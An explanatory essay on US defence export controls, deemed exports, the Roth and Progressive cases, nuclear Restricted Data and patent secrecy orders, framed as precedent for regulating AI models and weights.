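# US Defence Export Controls and Technical-Data Rules as Precedent for Regulating AI

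## How US law treats the sharing of information as an export

United States export controls are the federal rules on which goods, software and know-how may go to foreign countries and foreign people. Sharing controlled information with a foreign person counts as an export, even inside the country. An engineer who emails a controlled drawing to a factory in Spain has exported it, and so has an engineer who explains the drawing to a Spanish colleague in Ohio. Either act can require a government licence beforehand.

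In 2025 and 2026 the government began to apply this body of law to artificial intelligence. It first wrote a control for model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which let whoever holds them run it. In June 2026 it told the AI developer Anthropic to obtain a licence before supplying two of its models to any foreign person. By then, officials had spent decades treating drawings, lectures and computer code as exports, and most of the disputes that followed were about the same few definitions.

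### Two agencies and two lists

The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The regulations rest on section 38 of the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, which authorises the President to control trade in defence articles and defence services. According to *22 CFR Part 120*, which contains the ITAR's definitions, the President has delegated the export side of that power to the Secretary of State.

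The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which control dual-use items, meaning those with both civilian and military uses, and some less sensitive military items. The regulations now rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which the President signed that August as part of the annual defence authorisation act, according to BIS. ECRA also directs the President to control some activities by US persons, such as work connected with missiles, chemical weapons or foreign military intelligence services, whether or not they ship anything. The Atomic Energy Act separately controls nuclear weapons information.

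To find out which rules apply, an exporter first checks the State Department's US Munitions List. Each category usually lists finished weapons or vehicles first, then major systems and parts, then the technical data and services directly related to them. The State Department decides what goes on the list, with the Defense Department's agreement. It can designate an item that matches a listed one in performance, or one that gives "a critical military or intelligence advantage". A new item of that second kind is held in Category XXI until the department amends the category where it belongs. A listed item stays on the list even if the buyer has a civilian purpose, as a fire brigade would.

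A company that is unsure whether the Munitions List covers an item can file a commodity jurisdiction request with the State Department, which consults the Defense and Commerce Departments before deciding. The State Department must give a preliminary response within ten working days, and if it has not given a final answer after 45 days, the applicant can ask for faster handling.

Whatever the State Department does not control usually falls under the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR). According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the EAR apply to nearly every item in the United States and every item of US origin anywhere in the world. The Bureau lists the sensitive ones on the Commerce Control List, each under an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and labels everything else EAR99. An item can be "subject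 to the EAR" and still need no licence, because a licence is needed only where another part of the regulations requires one.

The largest practical difference between the State Department's controls on defence articles and the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) is when an exporter needs approval. Exporting a defence article requires State's approval unless an exemption applies, even when the customer is a close ally, while exporting an ordinary commercial item under the EAR usually requires no approval. State also requires US manufacturers of defence articles to register, even if they never export and have made such an article only once. It may refuse or revoke a licence whenever it considers this good for national security or foreign policy, or "otherwise advisable", and it takes the position that these decisions cannot be reviewed under the Administrative Procedure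 Act, the general statute for challenging agency decisions. An AI model on the Munitions List would therefore face much stricter controls than one on the Commerce Control List.

### What counts as controlled information, and as handing it over

The ITAR's term for controlled information is "technical data", defined as information "required for the design, development, production, manufacture, assembly, operation" or upkeep of a defence article (eCFR, *§ 120.33 Technical data*). Blueprints, photographs and instructions all qualify, as do the tolerances for a particular fighter's turbine blade. The definition also covers classified information about defence articles, information under an invention secrecy order, and software directly related to defence articles. It excludes basic marketing information, general descriptions of a system, and scientific and engineering principles commonly taught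 in schools and universities, such as those in an aerodynamics textbook.

The EAR uses the term "technology", which it defines as "information, in tangible or intangible form, necessary for the development, production or use" of an item, as quoted by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq in 2026. Both definitions depend on what the information can be used for, regardless of who wrote it down or whether anyone did.

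The ITAR also regulate defence services, a category with no general counterpart in the EAR. These include the "furnishing of assistance (including training) to foreign persons" in making, repairing, operating or destroying defence articles, and the military training of foreign forces, whether in the United States or abroad. Read literally, the definition does not require the assistance to involve technical data, so an American who trains a foreign air force's mechanics from a publicly available manual may still be providing a defence service. This category may be a useful precedent for AI because it covers assistance even when no document changes hands.

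Under the ITAR, releasing technical data includes letting a foreign person inspect an article in a way that reveals the data, or discussing the data with one aloud or in writing. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, written for the university's researchers, gives demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits as examples. Sharing a password or decryption key that opens controlled files also requires authorisation.

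A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident (green-card holder) or a protected individual, such as a refugee or a person with asylum. The term also covers foreign governments, and companies and other bodies not organised in the United States. A work or study visa does not change a person's status. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* list students, scholars, businesspeople and technical experts among those the rules cover.

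US law treats the release of controlled information to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's country, even though nothing has crossed a border. This is called a deemed export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* applies the rule to technology and to source code, the human-readable form of a program, but not to object code, the form that a machine runs. The ITAR version applies to technical data, which includes related software in either form. Both systems have a matching rule for releases abroad, called the deemed reexport. For example, a German firm that holds American data under licence may need further approval before it shows the data to an employee from a third country.

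The two systems define "that person's country" differently. BIS counts only the "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency". State counts "all countries in which the foreign person has held or holds citizenship", plus any country of current permanent residence. In a 2022 example from the law firm Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati (WSGR), a Haitian who later becomes a Canadian citizen is Canadian under the EAR, but both Haitian and Canadian under the ITAR.

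The stricter test causes trouble for employers abroad, because asking staff about past nationalities can break anti-discrimination law in Canada, Australia or the European Union. In February 2022 the State Department proposed to stop counting citizenships that a person no longer holds. The old wording is still in the regulations, so an engineer who gave up a citizenship twenty years ago can still need a licence because of it. For an AI company with an international staff, the choice of system would determine how many of its researchers could have access to a controlled model without a licence.

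### What the rules leave out

Both systems exempt information that is already public, though they define it differently. Under the EAR, unclassified technology or software is published once it is "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on an open website is enough. Submitting it to a journal or an open conference also qualifies if the author intends it to become public on acceptance. BIS excludes two kinds of material from this exemption, some encryption software and files that a machine tool or 3D printer can use directly to make a gun or its frame. Both exclusions come from disputes that a later section covers.

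The ITAR list the ways information can enter the public domain, including bookshops, subscriptions, public libraries, patents and open conferences in the United States. The internet is not on the list. The closest route to a web posting is "public release (i.e., unlimited distribution) in any form", which requires prior approval from the responsible government agency. A person who puts technical data online without that approval therefore cannot easily claim that posting them placed them in the public domain.

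The EAR exclusion for fundamental research covers work in science, engineering and mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish, provided that they have accepted no proprietary or national-security limits on publication. Results qualify if the researchers intend to publish them. Controlled technology that a sponsor supplies to the project remains controlled even if the project is open. BIS also warns that a result becomes subject to the EAR once an institution or company decides to keep it restricted or proprietary. If an AI laboratory publishes a paper on a training method but keeps the resulting weights to itself, BIS may therefore regulate the weights but not the paper. The ITAR exclusion is narrower and covers only research at accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States, so a company laboratory cannot use it.

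A third exclusion covers storage and transmission. A firm can keep unclassified technical data on a server in Ireland without exporting them if the data stay encrypted all the way from the sender to the intended recipient and no third party, including the cloud provider, receives the means of decryption. The State Department also sets a minimum strength for the encryption and bars the firm from intentionally storing the data in an embargoed country. The Bureau of Industry and Security has a parallel exclusion for technology and software, which bars storage in Country Group D:5, its list of countries under a US arms embargo. Under the ITAR, the recipient must be the sender, a US person in the United States or someone with authorisation, so disclosing the data to a foreign customer still requires authorisation even if they were encrypted in transit.

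### How the government imposes a control

BIS can require a licence in several ways, and its choice determines how quickly a control takes effect and how many people it binds.

List-based control is the usual kind. Each ECCN lists one or more reasons for control, and a table called the Country Chart shows which destinations need a licence for each reason. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy*, technology for producing certain toxins needs a licence for every destination, including Canada and the United Kingdom, while some nuclear-related items need one only for China, Macau and a short list of other countries. Exporters can look up the licence requirements in advance, but officials must first describe the item in technical terms precise enough to publish, which is hard for a product whose maker discovers its abilities by testing.

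End-use and end-user controls depend on who will receive an item and what they will use it for. *§ 744.1 General provisions*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), introduces prohibitions on sending items to defined nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons activities without authorisation. These prohibitions can apply even to EAR99 items that could otherwise be exported without a licence. BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) added military-intelligence end uses in certain countries and restricted what US persons may do to support them. BIS also keeps lists of named parties. The best known is the Entity List, which the National Law Review describes as foreign parties subject to special licence requirements and strict review.

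An is-informed letter applies an end-use control only to the company that receives it. In the letter, BIS tells the company that particular exports now need a licence because of the risk BIS sees in them. BIS can do this without public rulemaking. Under the provision on military intelligence, the test is an unacceptable risk of diversion to a military-intelligence use or user in countries of concern. Commerce cited that provision in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic. BIS has a similar power over foreign-made goods, but only two named senior officials can give or direct the notice, and a signed letter must follow any oral notice within two working days. A company that has received no letter must still comply with every other requirement.

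The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to items made entirely outside the United States. A foreign-made item becomes subject to the EAR when it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or when it comes from a plant whose essential equipment, including testing equipment, is itself such a product. BIS applies each version of the rule to specified destinations or customers. Under one version, a chip made abroad on equipment derived from listed US technology needs a US licence if the buyer or an intermediary in the sale is a company with a particular footnote on the Entity List.

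Foreign goods that contain controlled US parts generally fall under the EAR once those parts exceed 25 per cent of the goods' value, or 10 per cent for a few destinations. If the parts are military items on the Commerce Control List and the goods are bound for Country Group D:5, any amount is enough.

Finally, BIS can place an item that no ECCN yet describes in the temporary 0Y521 series while it decides whether to write a permanent entry. The Y stands for a letter that marks the type of item, so 0D521 is for software and 0E521 is for technology. The series is the EAR's nearest equivalent to Category XXI of the Munitions List. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use it for AI models and publish the technical thresholds that concern it, so that all developers face the same test. That would answer one complaint about is-informed letters, that firms that don't receive one can only guess what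 the thresholds are.

Penalties are severe in both systems. Under the EAR, the maximum is $1 million and 20 years in prison for a wilful criminal violation, and about $377,700 per civil violation, according to the reference site PolicyRisk. PolicyRisk takes the civil figure from the main sanctions statute, so the exact ECRA cap may differ slightly. The Arms Export Control Act sets the same criminal maximum, but the civil maximum under the ITAR is higher, at more than $1.2 million per violation in 2025. Exclusion can hurt a company more than the fine. The State Department generally bars anyone convicted of, or only charged with, one of a long list of crimes from ITAR-regulated activity, and BIS can put a violator on its Denied Persons List.

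### One drawing under both systems

Suppose an engineer in Ohio, a US citizen, has an unclassified drawing of a part for a military drone. Without a licence, she emails it to a machine shop in Poland, explains it to a colleague in the next office, and posts it on a public website. The colleague is a Haitian who became a Canadian citizen and has no green card. How US law treats each of these acts depends on which export-control list the part is on.

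| Act | Part on the Munitions List (ITAR) | Part under the EAR |
|---|---|---|
| Emails the drawing to Poland | Export of technical data. She needed State's approval or an exemption. | Export of technology. She needed a licence only if the drawing's ECCN requires one for Poland, or if the customer or end use does. |
| Explains it in Ohio | Deemed export to both Haiti and Canada, and probably a defence service as well. | Deemed export to Canada alone, where a licence is less likely to be necessary. |
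| Posts it online | No clear route into the public domain without government approval, so probably another unauthorised release. | The drawing becomes published and leaves the EAR. |

If the colleague had held a green card, the conversation in Ohio would not have needed approval under either system. Encrypting the email would not have removed the need for approval under the ITAR, because the Polish shop was meant to read the drawing and had no authorisation to receive it.

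Under the EAR, the order of events also matters. Had she posted the drawing first, the email and the conversation would have concerned published information, and neither would have needed a licence. Posting it last does not excuse the earlier acts. The EAR can therefore require a licence to show a drawing to one foreign colleague but not to publish it to the whole world. This makes some sense, since the government can do little about information that everyone already has, and a rule that punished publication would be hard to reconcile with free speech. But it also means that a firm can take technology out of the EAR by publishing it. The 2025 control on model weights, ECCN 4E091, likewise did not cover openly published weights.

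### Why AI models fit awkwardly

An AI model is a file, a service and a source of new information, and the definitions above were written with the file in mind. Weights are much like the engineer's drawing because someone can copy them to a server abroad or hand them to a foreign colleague, and BIS classified them in 2025 as a kind of technology. But most customers of the leading American developers never receive the weights. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the weights stay on servers in the United States while access to the model's capabilities crosses the border. The June 2026 order raised the question of whether that access is itself an export. The model's output is even harder to classify. When prompted, a model might give manufacturing steps that no engineer has written down for a controlled part. Such an answer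 could qualify as technical data under ITAR, because the definition depends on what information is for. Yet the rules assume that an exporter knows what is in the drawing and decides whom to show it to, whereas a developer whose model answers millions of questions a day has usually not seen an answer before the customer does.

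## A university researcher convicted over technical data

John Reece Roth was an electrical engineering professor at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville and an expert on plasma, a gas that conducts electricity. In 2008 a federal jury convicted him of exporting technical data, mainly by allowing two foreign graduate students at his university access to it. Courthouse News described the conviction as reportedly the first of its kind. Nobody in the case had shipped a weapon, and the devices described in the data had not yet flown on any aircraft.

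### The contract, the students and the trip

In October 2003 the US Air Force asked for proposals to develop plasma actuators for controlling small military drones. These devices use plasma to alter the flow of air over a surface. Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a Knoxville company in which Roth owned a minority stake, won the design phase in May 2004 and later the testing phase. According to the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Tennessee, Roth knew that the project's funding under "6.2", the Pentagon's budget code for applied research, implied export controls (*USA v. John Roth, et al*, 2011). He signed a subcontract acknowledging that the testing phase was subject to export controls. The contract and the subcontract also barred foreign nationals from the project.

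Roth nevertheless proposed two of his research assistants, Truman Bonds, an American, and Xin Dai, a Chinese citizen. Daniel Sherman, a former student of Roth's who helped run the company, objected to Dai, so they agreed that Bonds would handle the controlled data at the company and Dai would work at the university without it. The arrangement lasted about two months. In July 2005, according to the *Government's Trial Brief*, which the U.S. Attorney's Office filed in 2008, the company told Bonds, with Roth's consent, to start sending his weekly reports to Dai. That autumn the company installed a "Force Stand" in the university laboratory, an instrument for measuring the forces the actuators produced. Dai used it routinely, and an Iranian student, Sirous Nourgostar, got a tour and a detailed explanation of how it worked.

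In spring 2006 Roth wanted Nourgostar to replace Dai, who was about to graduate. The company's project manager replied that "for obvious security reasons, your Iranian student is not going to be acceptable". Roth then asked the university's export control officer, Robin Witherspoon, to seek a licence, and she learned from him that Dai had already worked on the project for a year without one. She concluded that the data were export-controlled, and Dai left the project. Roth was about to lecture in China, and Witherspoon and the company's managers warned him not to disclose any part of the project there.

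Roth left a few days later with a weekly report on paper, more reports on a flash drive, and a laptop holding a proposal to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. The proposal contained controlled information from Boeing. Nobody opened the electronic files in China, but Roth asked Dai to send him a draft paper containing project data, through the email account of a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai. When customs officers inspected him on his return, he was carrying a printed copy of Witherspoon's warning.

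Prosecutors charged each document or act separately. Eight counts covered six weekly and two quarterly reports that reached Dai, and two more covered Dai's work on the Force Stand and Nourgostar's tour. Roth faced fifteen counts of unlicensed export, one of conspiracy and one of wire fraud, which alleged that he had deprived the state of Tennessee of his honest services as its employee. The jury convicted him on all seventeen, and in July 2009 the trial judge sentenced him to four years in prison. To prove an illegal export, the government had to show that he exported something on the Munitions List, that he had no licence and that he acted wilfully, but not that China or Iran had gained anything.

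### Why the usual freedom of university research did not apply

Most university research is exempt from export controls as fundamental research, but only while the researchers accept no limits on publication. A professor can therefore lose the exemption by signing a contract that restricts publication, even before any experiments begin.

Roth's project lost the fundamental-research exclusion because its results were subject to restrictions. The Air Force contract identified the quarterly reports, the test plan and the final report as export-controlled, and the subcontract he signed cited the clause restricting such data. Later, when he considered publishing the draft paper, the dean of engineering told him he needed the university's approval to present Dai's results. He never received it, and in August 2007 he emailed the paper to Nourgostar anyway.

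Roth had told Witherspoon that the project was military but that its subject was in the public domain. He was partly right, since he and Sherman had already published a paper on how plasma devices affect airflow, which anyone could read and discuss. But publishing a theory does not put later measurements of actuators built for a specific drone in the public domain. On appeal he dropped this argument and claimed instead that the data did not yet concern a weapon.

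### Data that came before the weapon

The contract called for tests in a wind tunnel and then on a commercially available aircraft, which was not on the Munitions List. Roth left the project before the company or the Air Force had put an actuator on any aircraft. He argued that his data therefore had no connection to a military aircraft.

The Sixth Circuit rejected this argument. Technical data include information required for the "design" and "development" of a defence article, and the judges reasoned that these words cover every stage of a project, including those before a military device exists. The court looked to the project's final objective, which was to put the actuators on military drones. The Force Stand was covered for the same reason. It was a laboratory instrument that would never fly, but the company had designed it specifically to collect data for the drone project.

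Under the Arms Export Control Act, judges may not review whether an item belongs on the Munitions List. Prosecutors argued that the State Department's finding about a particular item was also beyond review, but the appeal judges did examine whether Roth's data and instrument met the regulatory definitions, and agreed with the government that they did. An AI developer in Roth's position could argue that its files were unrelated to military drones, but not that military drones should be removed from the list.

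### What "wilfully" required

The export offence applies only to someone who acts "willfully". Roth wanted the jury to acquit unless prosecutors proved he knew that the items were on the Munitions List. The trial judge instead told jurors that Roth must have intended to do something he knew was unlawful, and that they could not convict him for acting by mistake or with "a good faith belief that the conduct was lawful".

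The Sixth Circuit upheld that instruction, relying on *Bryan v. United States*, a 1998 Supreme Court case about unlicensed gun dealing. The Supreme Court had required knowledge of the specific law for complicated tax and banking offences, where an ordinary person might break a rule innocently. The Sixth Circuit thought exporting defence articles was different because only educated people with unusual access to military technology could do it. The export lawyer Burns (2011) noted that the court had joined four other circuits in this looser reading, while the Eighth Circuit appeared to require knowledge that the item was on the list.

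The distinction mattered little in Roth's case, because he had noted in his own project plan that the work was subject to export controls and had ignored several warnings. It matters more to a researcher who receives a file without knowing where it came from. That researcher would have a good defence to a criminal charge, but the State Department can impose civil penalties without proving wilfulness.

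### The effect on campuses

Universities were already dealing with these restrictions before Roth's trial. The Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Warns of Possible University Export Control Violations* (2006) highlighted a finding in a report published that year by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO found that government and industry officials were increasingly adding disclosure limits to contracts for research that universities considered fundamental.

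GAO's *Export Controls* (2020) draws on visits to nine universities, a sample too small to represent the whole sector. All nine sent research proposals through an office that flagged possible export-controlled work, and seven tracked the controlled items they held. For export-controlled work, universities write technology control plans, which set out who may have access and how the laboratory will keep everyone else out. Some also use separate computer networks. The plans restrict access by nationality because the law does, and the division of work between Bonds and Dai was a simple version of such a plan. Compliance was uneven, particularly at the universities that spent less on research. Four of the nine did no risk assessment, and two gave staff no formal training.

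University associations told the auditors that the Defense Department was increasingly putting publication restrictions into contracts for work that universities considered fundamental research, and that some universities may refuse such contracts because they accept only fundamental research. This is testimony from interested parties, not a count of refused contracts. But the department admitted that some of its officials had misinterpreted the term "fundamental research". This can happen when a programme officer who understands the science describes a project as fundamental research and a contracting officer then adds a standard clause limiting publication. If the university accepts the clause, the exemption ends, even if the clause should not have been there. The department did not require programme officers or contracting officers to take its export control training. It agreed to issue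 clearer guidance.

Enforcement can also cast suspicion on normal university behaviour. One association official told GAO that, at a 2015 briefing, the FBI asked universities to report researchers who had published in international journals and graduate students who worked late in the laboratory.

The prosecution of Xiaoxing Xi, a physics professor at Temple University in Philadelphia, shows how much harm a technical mistake can do. In May 2015 FBI agents held his family at gunpoint, searched the house and took him away for questioning. According to the Third Circuit's opinion in *Xi v. Haugen* (2023), prosecutors had accused him of sending Chinese contacts sensitive information about a "pocket heater", a superconductor device belonging to an American company. They charged him with wire fraud, not an export offence. They dropped the case within months, after realising that his emails did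 not concern the pocket heater.

Xi and his family sued. According to The New York Sun's *Temple Professor Seeks To Reinstate Lawsuit Against FBI*, Xi accuses the FBI agent of knowingly making false statements and says that agents targeted him because of his Chinese ethnicity. The government replied that it had probable cause. In 2023 the appeal court revived the lawsuit, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Appellate court revives suit from Temple professor falsely accused of spying* reported, but would not let Xi claim damages from the agent personally.

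Roth's prosecutors had a contract that described the data as controlled, State Department certificates for the individual documents and a technical expert to explain them. The case against Xi depended on what the emails were about, and the investigators got that wrong. An agent judging whether a set of model weights came from a weapons project could make the same mistake, because nobody can tell what weights are for by reading them.

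### A defence contract at an AI laboratory

Suppose the Air Force pays an AI company to train a model that steers a military drone towards vehicles it recognises on video, and the company tests early versions on a hobby drone. Under the reasoning in *Roth*, notes on how engineers shrank the model to fit the military drone's processor would be technical data from the start, as would training code written for its camera. The finished weights are probably the clearest case, because the drone cannot find its targets without them and technical data include software directly related to a defence article. A simulator built only to score the model would resemble the Force Stand.

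If a Chinese engineer at the company opened the training log, the company would have exported it to China. The ITAR exemption for fundamental research would not help, since a company cannot use it and a university would lose it by accepting limits on publication.

The ITAR would not cover other files on the same computers, such as published papers on neural networks and the general training software that the company already used for its commercial products. A language model that the company built for ordinary customers before the contract probably does not become technical data merely because the Air Force later buys access to it. If engineers then fine-tune a copy for the drone, the new weights are probably technical data.

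An improvement that the contract pays for but the company also uses in its commercial model is much harder to classify. *Roth* does not settle this, because Roth admitted that all his data were for eventual military use, so the judges never had to separate military from civilian results. A company in that position could ask the State Department for a commodity jurisdiction ruling before giving foreign staff access.

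### The argument over academic AI research

Some AI researchers fear that restrictions like these will spread from weapons projects to their whole field. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that once autonomous weapons become central to national defence, governments will treat machine learning itself as a defence technology. They expect limits on publication, travel and visas like those once placed on nuclear scientists, and note that the United States already bars some Chinese researchers. They also cite Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who founded China's rocket programme after the United States expelled him early in the Cold War.

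They argue mainly that such limits would not work, because machine-learning code and expertise have already spread around the world and weapons that use them often need only modest hardware. The maker of the V-Bat, a drone that can fly in autonomous swarms, lists a processor capable of 100 trillion operations a second, while US chip controls at the time began at 4,800 trillion. The argument is weaker for large language models, which need expensive chips. The same paper describes companies offering these models as advisers to military commanders. A later paper, *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025), predicts that controls on software and algorithms will follow those on hardware.

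The security case concerns people as well as files. GAO's *Export Controls* (2022) reports that US agencies believe foreign governments target university research, and that some students and scholars take advantage of open laboratories to collect information for them. A State Department official wrote in 2020 that China, through its strategy of merging civilian and military research, seeks the "know how" and "know why" of advanced science. Graduates can take such knowledge abroad without carrying anything a customs inspection would find.

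Public evidence of how often this happens is limited. Export Compliance Daily's *Trends in University Disclosures Include Possible Entity List Violations, Biohazards, BIS Says* (2024) reports that universities disclosed possibly illegal exports to organisations on the Entity List at least nine times in ten years. This small count includes only what universities noticed and chose to report. University officials complained to GAO that the FBI often cited cases more than ten years old, and that officials could not share the classified briefings with researchers. The agencies were not well placed to judge the risk themselves. In 2022 the Commerce Department had no risk factors for choosing which universities to visit, and the Department of Homeland Security had ranked about 150 universities using just one.

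The two sides are closer on weapons work than this suggests. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would protect trained weapon models and military datasets while leaving general AI research open, which is roughly the boundary set in *Roth*. The GAO interviews suggest that the greater risk to academic AI research is a clause restricting publication in an ordinary Defense Department contract, because it can bring open work under export controls without any new rule. The 2025 paper recommends that universities disclose their military funding and make sure that students choose to join classified work. Dai joined the drone project when Roth assigned him to it by letter.

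## Nuclear weapons information that is secret from its creation

Roth's contract warned him that his data were controlled, and he broke the law by letting foreign students work with them. Nuclear weapons law can apply without a warning and without any foreigner being involved. Information on how to design a nuclear weapon is secret as soon as someone produces it, even if that person is a private citizen who has never worked for the government. Lawyers call such information "born secret", and no other US control on information is as strict.

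### Restricted Data

The army kept the wartime atomic bomb project under strict secrecy, and Congress continued that secrecy in peacetime with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. A history of classification published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes that Act and its 1954 successor as the only US statutes to set up a programme for restricting information. Most other government secrets depend on presidential orders, which require an official to decide that a piece of information deserves classification, whereas the Atomic Energy Act requires no such decision.

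The Atomic Energy Act defines a category called Restricted Data, which covers "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is for data that the government has declassified or removed from the category. Energy Department regulations in the eCFR still repeat this wording. The definition does not depend on who produced the data or whether they are already public, so a physicist's private notes can be as secret as a blueprint from a weapons laboratory. It also does not require a human author, which matters for AI systems that produce weapons information, the subject of a later section.

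The Act makes it a crime to disclose Restricted Data "with reason to believe" that the data will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, even if the recipient is an American. The government can also ask a court to stop a disclosure before it happens.

Only the government can release the data. The Energy Department, which inherited the job from the Atomic Energy Commission, must keep the data under review and declassify whatever it can publish without undue risk to national security. If the data mainly concern the military use of weapons, the Defense Department must agree. The two departments can also move such data into a category called Formerly Restricted Data, where, despite the name, they stay classified under the ordinary rules for defence secrets. The U.S. Code allows officials to return weapon-design information to the stricter Restricted Data category if national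 security requires it.

Under the EAR, an author can release his own idea from control by publishing it, but he can't do this with Restricted Data, even if he considers the idea harmless. Private companies can get permits to see some Restricted Data, but the Code of Federal Regulations excludes weapon design from these permits.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He had written it for The Progressive, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, which maintained that any diligent researcher could find everything in the article. The magazine's managing editor sent a copy to the Energy Department and asked officials to check its accuracy. They replied that a significant part of it was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine refused, and on 8 March the government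 sued.

Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication the next day and, later that month, issued an injunction to last until a full trial. His opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979) remains the fullest judicial account of how the Restricted Data rules apply to a private author.

The government went as far as arguing that it could restrict even public information if an author had combined it into something dangerous. Warren did not need to accept that argument, because he found that some of the article's design concepts were new. Hans Bethe, a Nobel-winning physicist who had worked on the wartime bomb, had sworn that the public literature did not contain them. Warren also thought that Morland's skill counted against the magazine. The British physicist G. I. Taylor had calculated the power of the first atomic explosion from photographs in Life magazine, and Warren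 took this as proof that an able person can work out secrets from material that does not reveal them to others.

He worried that the article might save a medium-sized country time by steering it past "blind alleys". He did not think it would let anyone build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, since that takes a large industry and many scientists. Only five countries had the weapon 26 years after the first American test. He added that basic ideas can be surprisingly easy to miss, citing French physicists in the 1930s who overlooked a key feature of the chain reaction for about a year.

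The magazine relied on the First Amendment. Judges are very reluctant to allow a prior restraint, an order that forbids publication in advance, and in 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren found that case different because the papers were historical, the government had shown little harm beyond embarrassment, and no specific statute had covered them. He compared publishing the article to publishing troop movements in wartime, which the Supreme Court had suggested in 1931 the government could prevent.

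Warren decided the case on a "disparity of risk". If he wrongly stopped the article, someone could correct the mistake later, but if he wrongly allowed it, the result might be nuclear war. The argument is powerful, but it works for almost any danger that is large enough. Warren found that the article could help some countries develop nuclear weapons faster, but he never estimated how likely that was to lead to a war.

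Warren was uneasy about the result. The Federation of American Scientists had urged a settlement, warning that the same conflict could arise over other technologies, such as genetic engineering. Warren offered to appoint five mediators, including weapons scientists and journalists, but the mediation did not happen and he issued the injunction.

### Why no higher court ruled

While the magazine's appeal was pending, the secret became public in other ways. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn listing published sources that revealed it. The Energy Department classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then described the secret in a letter to another senator, which a newspaper also published. When the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, the government classified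 his answer and would not let the defendants read it.

The government then abandoned the case. The entry for the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) contains little more than case numbers, the date 1 October and the word "dismissed", although according to the encyclopedia the appeals court vacated the injunction. The Progressive ran the article as its cover story that November, after court orders had delayed publication by more than six months.

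Therefore, no appeals court has decided whether the government can stop a private author from publishing Restricted Data. Warren's ruling does not bind other judges, and it did not rest on the statute alone. He found that the article contained new and dangerous ideas, and added that he would have granted the injunction without the statute. The government would find it much harder to win a case about information that was wholly public or only slightly dangerous. A company ordered not to publish an AI paper today could cite the Pentagon Papers decision and later free-speech rulings on software.

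### Permission to help a foreign nuclear programme

Much nuclear knowledge concerns power stations, and the government wants American companies to sell some of it abroad. But the Atomic Energy Act forbids Americans to help produce special nuclear material abroad, even indirectly, unless the Secretary of Energy authorises it. The regulations in 10 CFR Part 810 explain how companies can get that authorisation.

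Part 810's requirements depend on the country and the activity. An American engineer who advises a Canadian utility on running a reactor can usually rely on a general authorisation and report the work afterwards. The same advice to a Chinese utility needs a specific authorisation, which the Secretary can give only with the State Department's agreement. Help with enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel needs specific authorisation for every country, because those processes can also produce material for bombs. Part 810 covers advice and training as well as documents and, much like the deemed-export rules, applies to sharing technology with foreign nationals working in the United States. It excludes public information and fundamental research.

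This would be a more workable model for AI than Restricted Data. The government could let American laboratories help allied companies train ordinary models, require permission for the same help to China, and reserve the strictest rules for a few dangerous activities in any country. Nuclear officials can list the dangerous activities in their field with confidence because the physics of making bomb material has not changed since the 1940s, but an AI regulator would have to revise its list as methods changed.

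### Secrecy orders on private patents

Outside nuclear weapons, the closest equivalent to "born secret" is the government's power to keep inventions in patent applications secret. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office screens every application for sensitive subjects and sends some to defence agencies. If the head of an agency concludes that disclosure would be "detrimental to national security", the Patent Office must issue a secrecy order, withhold the patent and keep the application unpublished. An applicant who wilfully discloses the invention without permission can be fined up to $10,000 and imprisoned for up to two years, according to Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*. An order lasts a year, but the agency can have it renewed indefinitely.

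USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) describes three types of secrecy order. The most permissive covers material whose publication by the Patent Office would breach export controls, and it lets the applicant use the invention widely as long as nobody exports it unlawfully. The second covers classified information, and the third is a general order for everything else. The export-control type closes a gap in the ITAR, which treat a published patent as public. Without it, a contractor could put the drawing of a missile part in the public domain by patenting the part.

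Agencies imposed 674 new secrecy orders in the five fiscal years to 2024, including 355 of the export-control type, according to Patent Office figures in FAS's *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The total number of orders in force has risen steadily.

| Fiscal year | In force at year end | New orders | Rescinded | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
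| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |
| 2025 | 6,543 | 102 | 30 | 18 |

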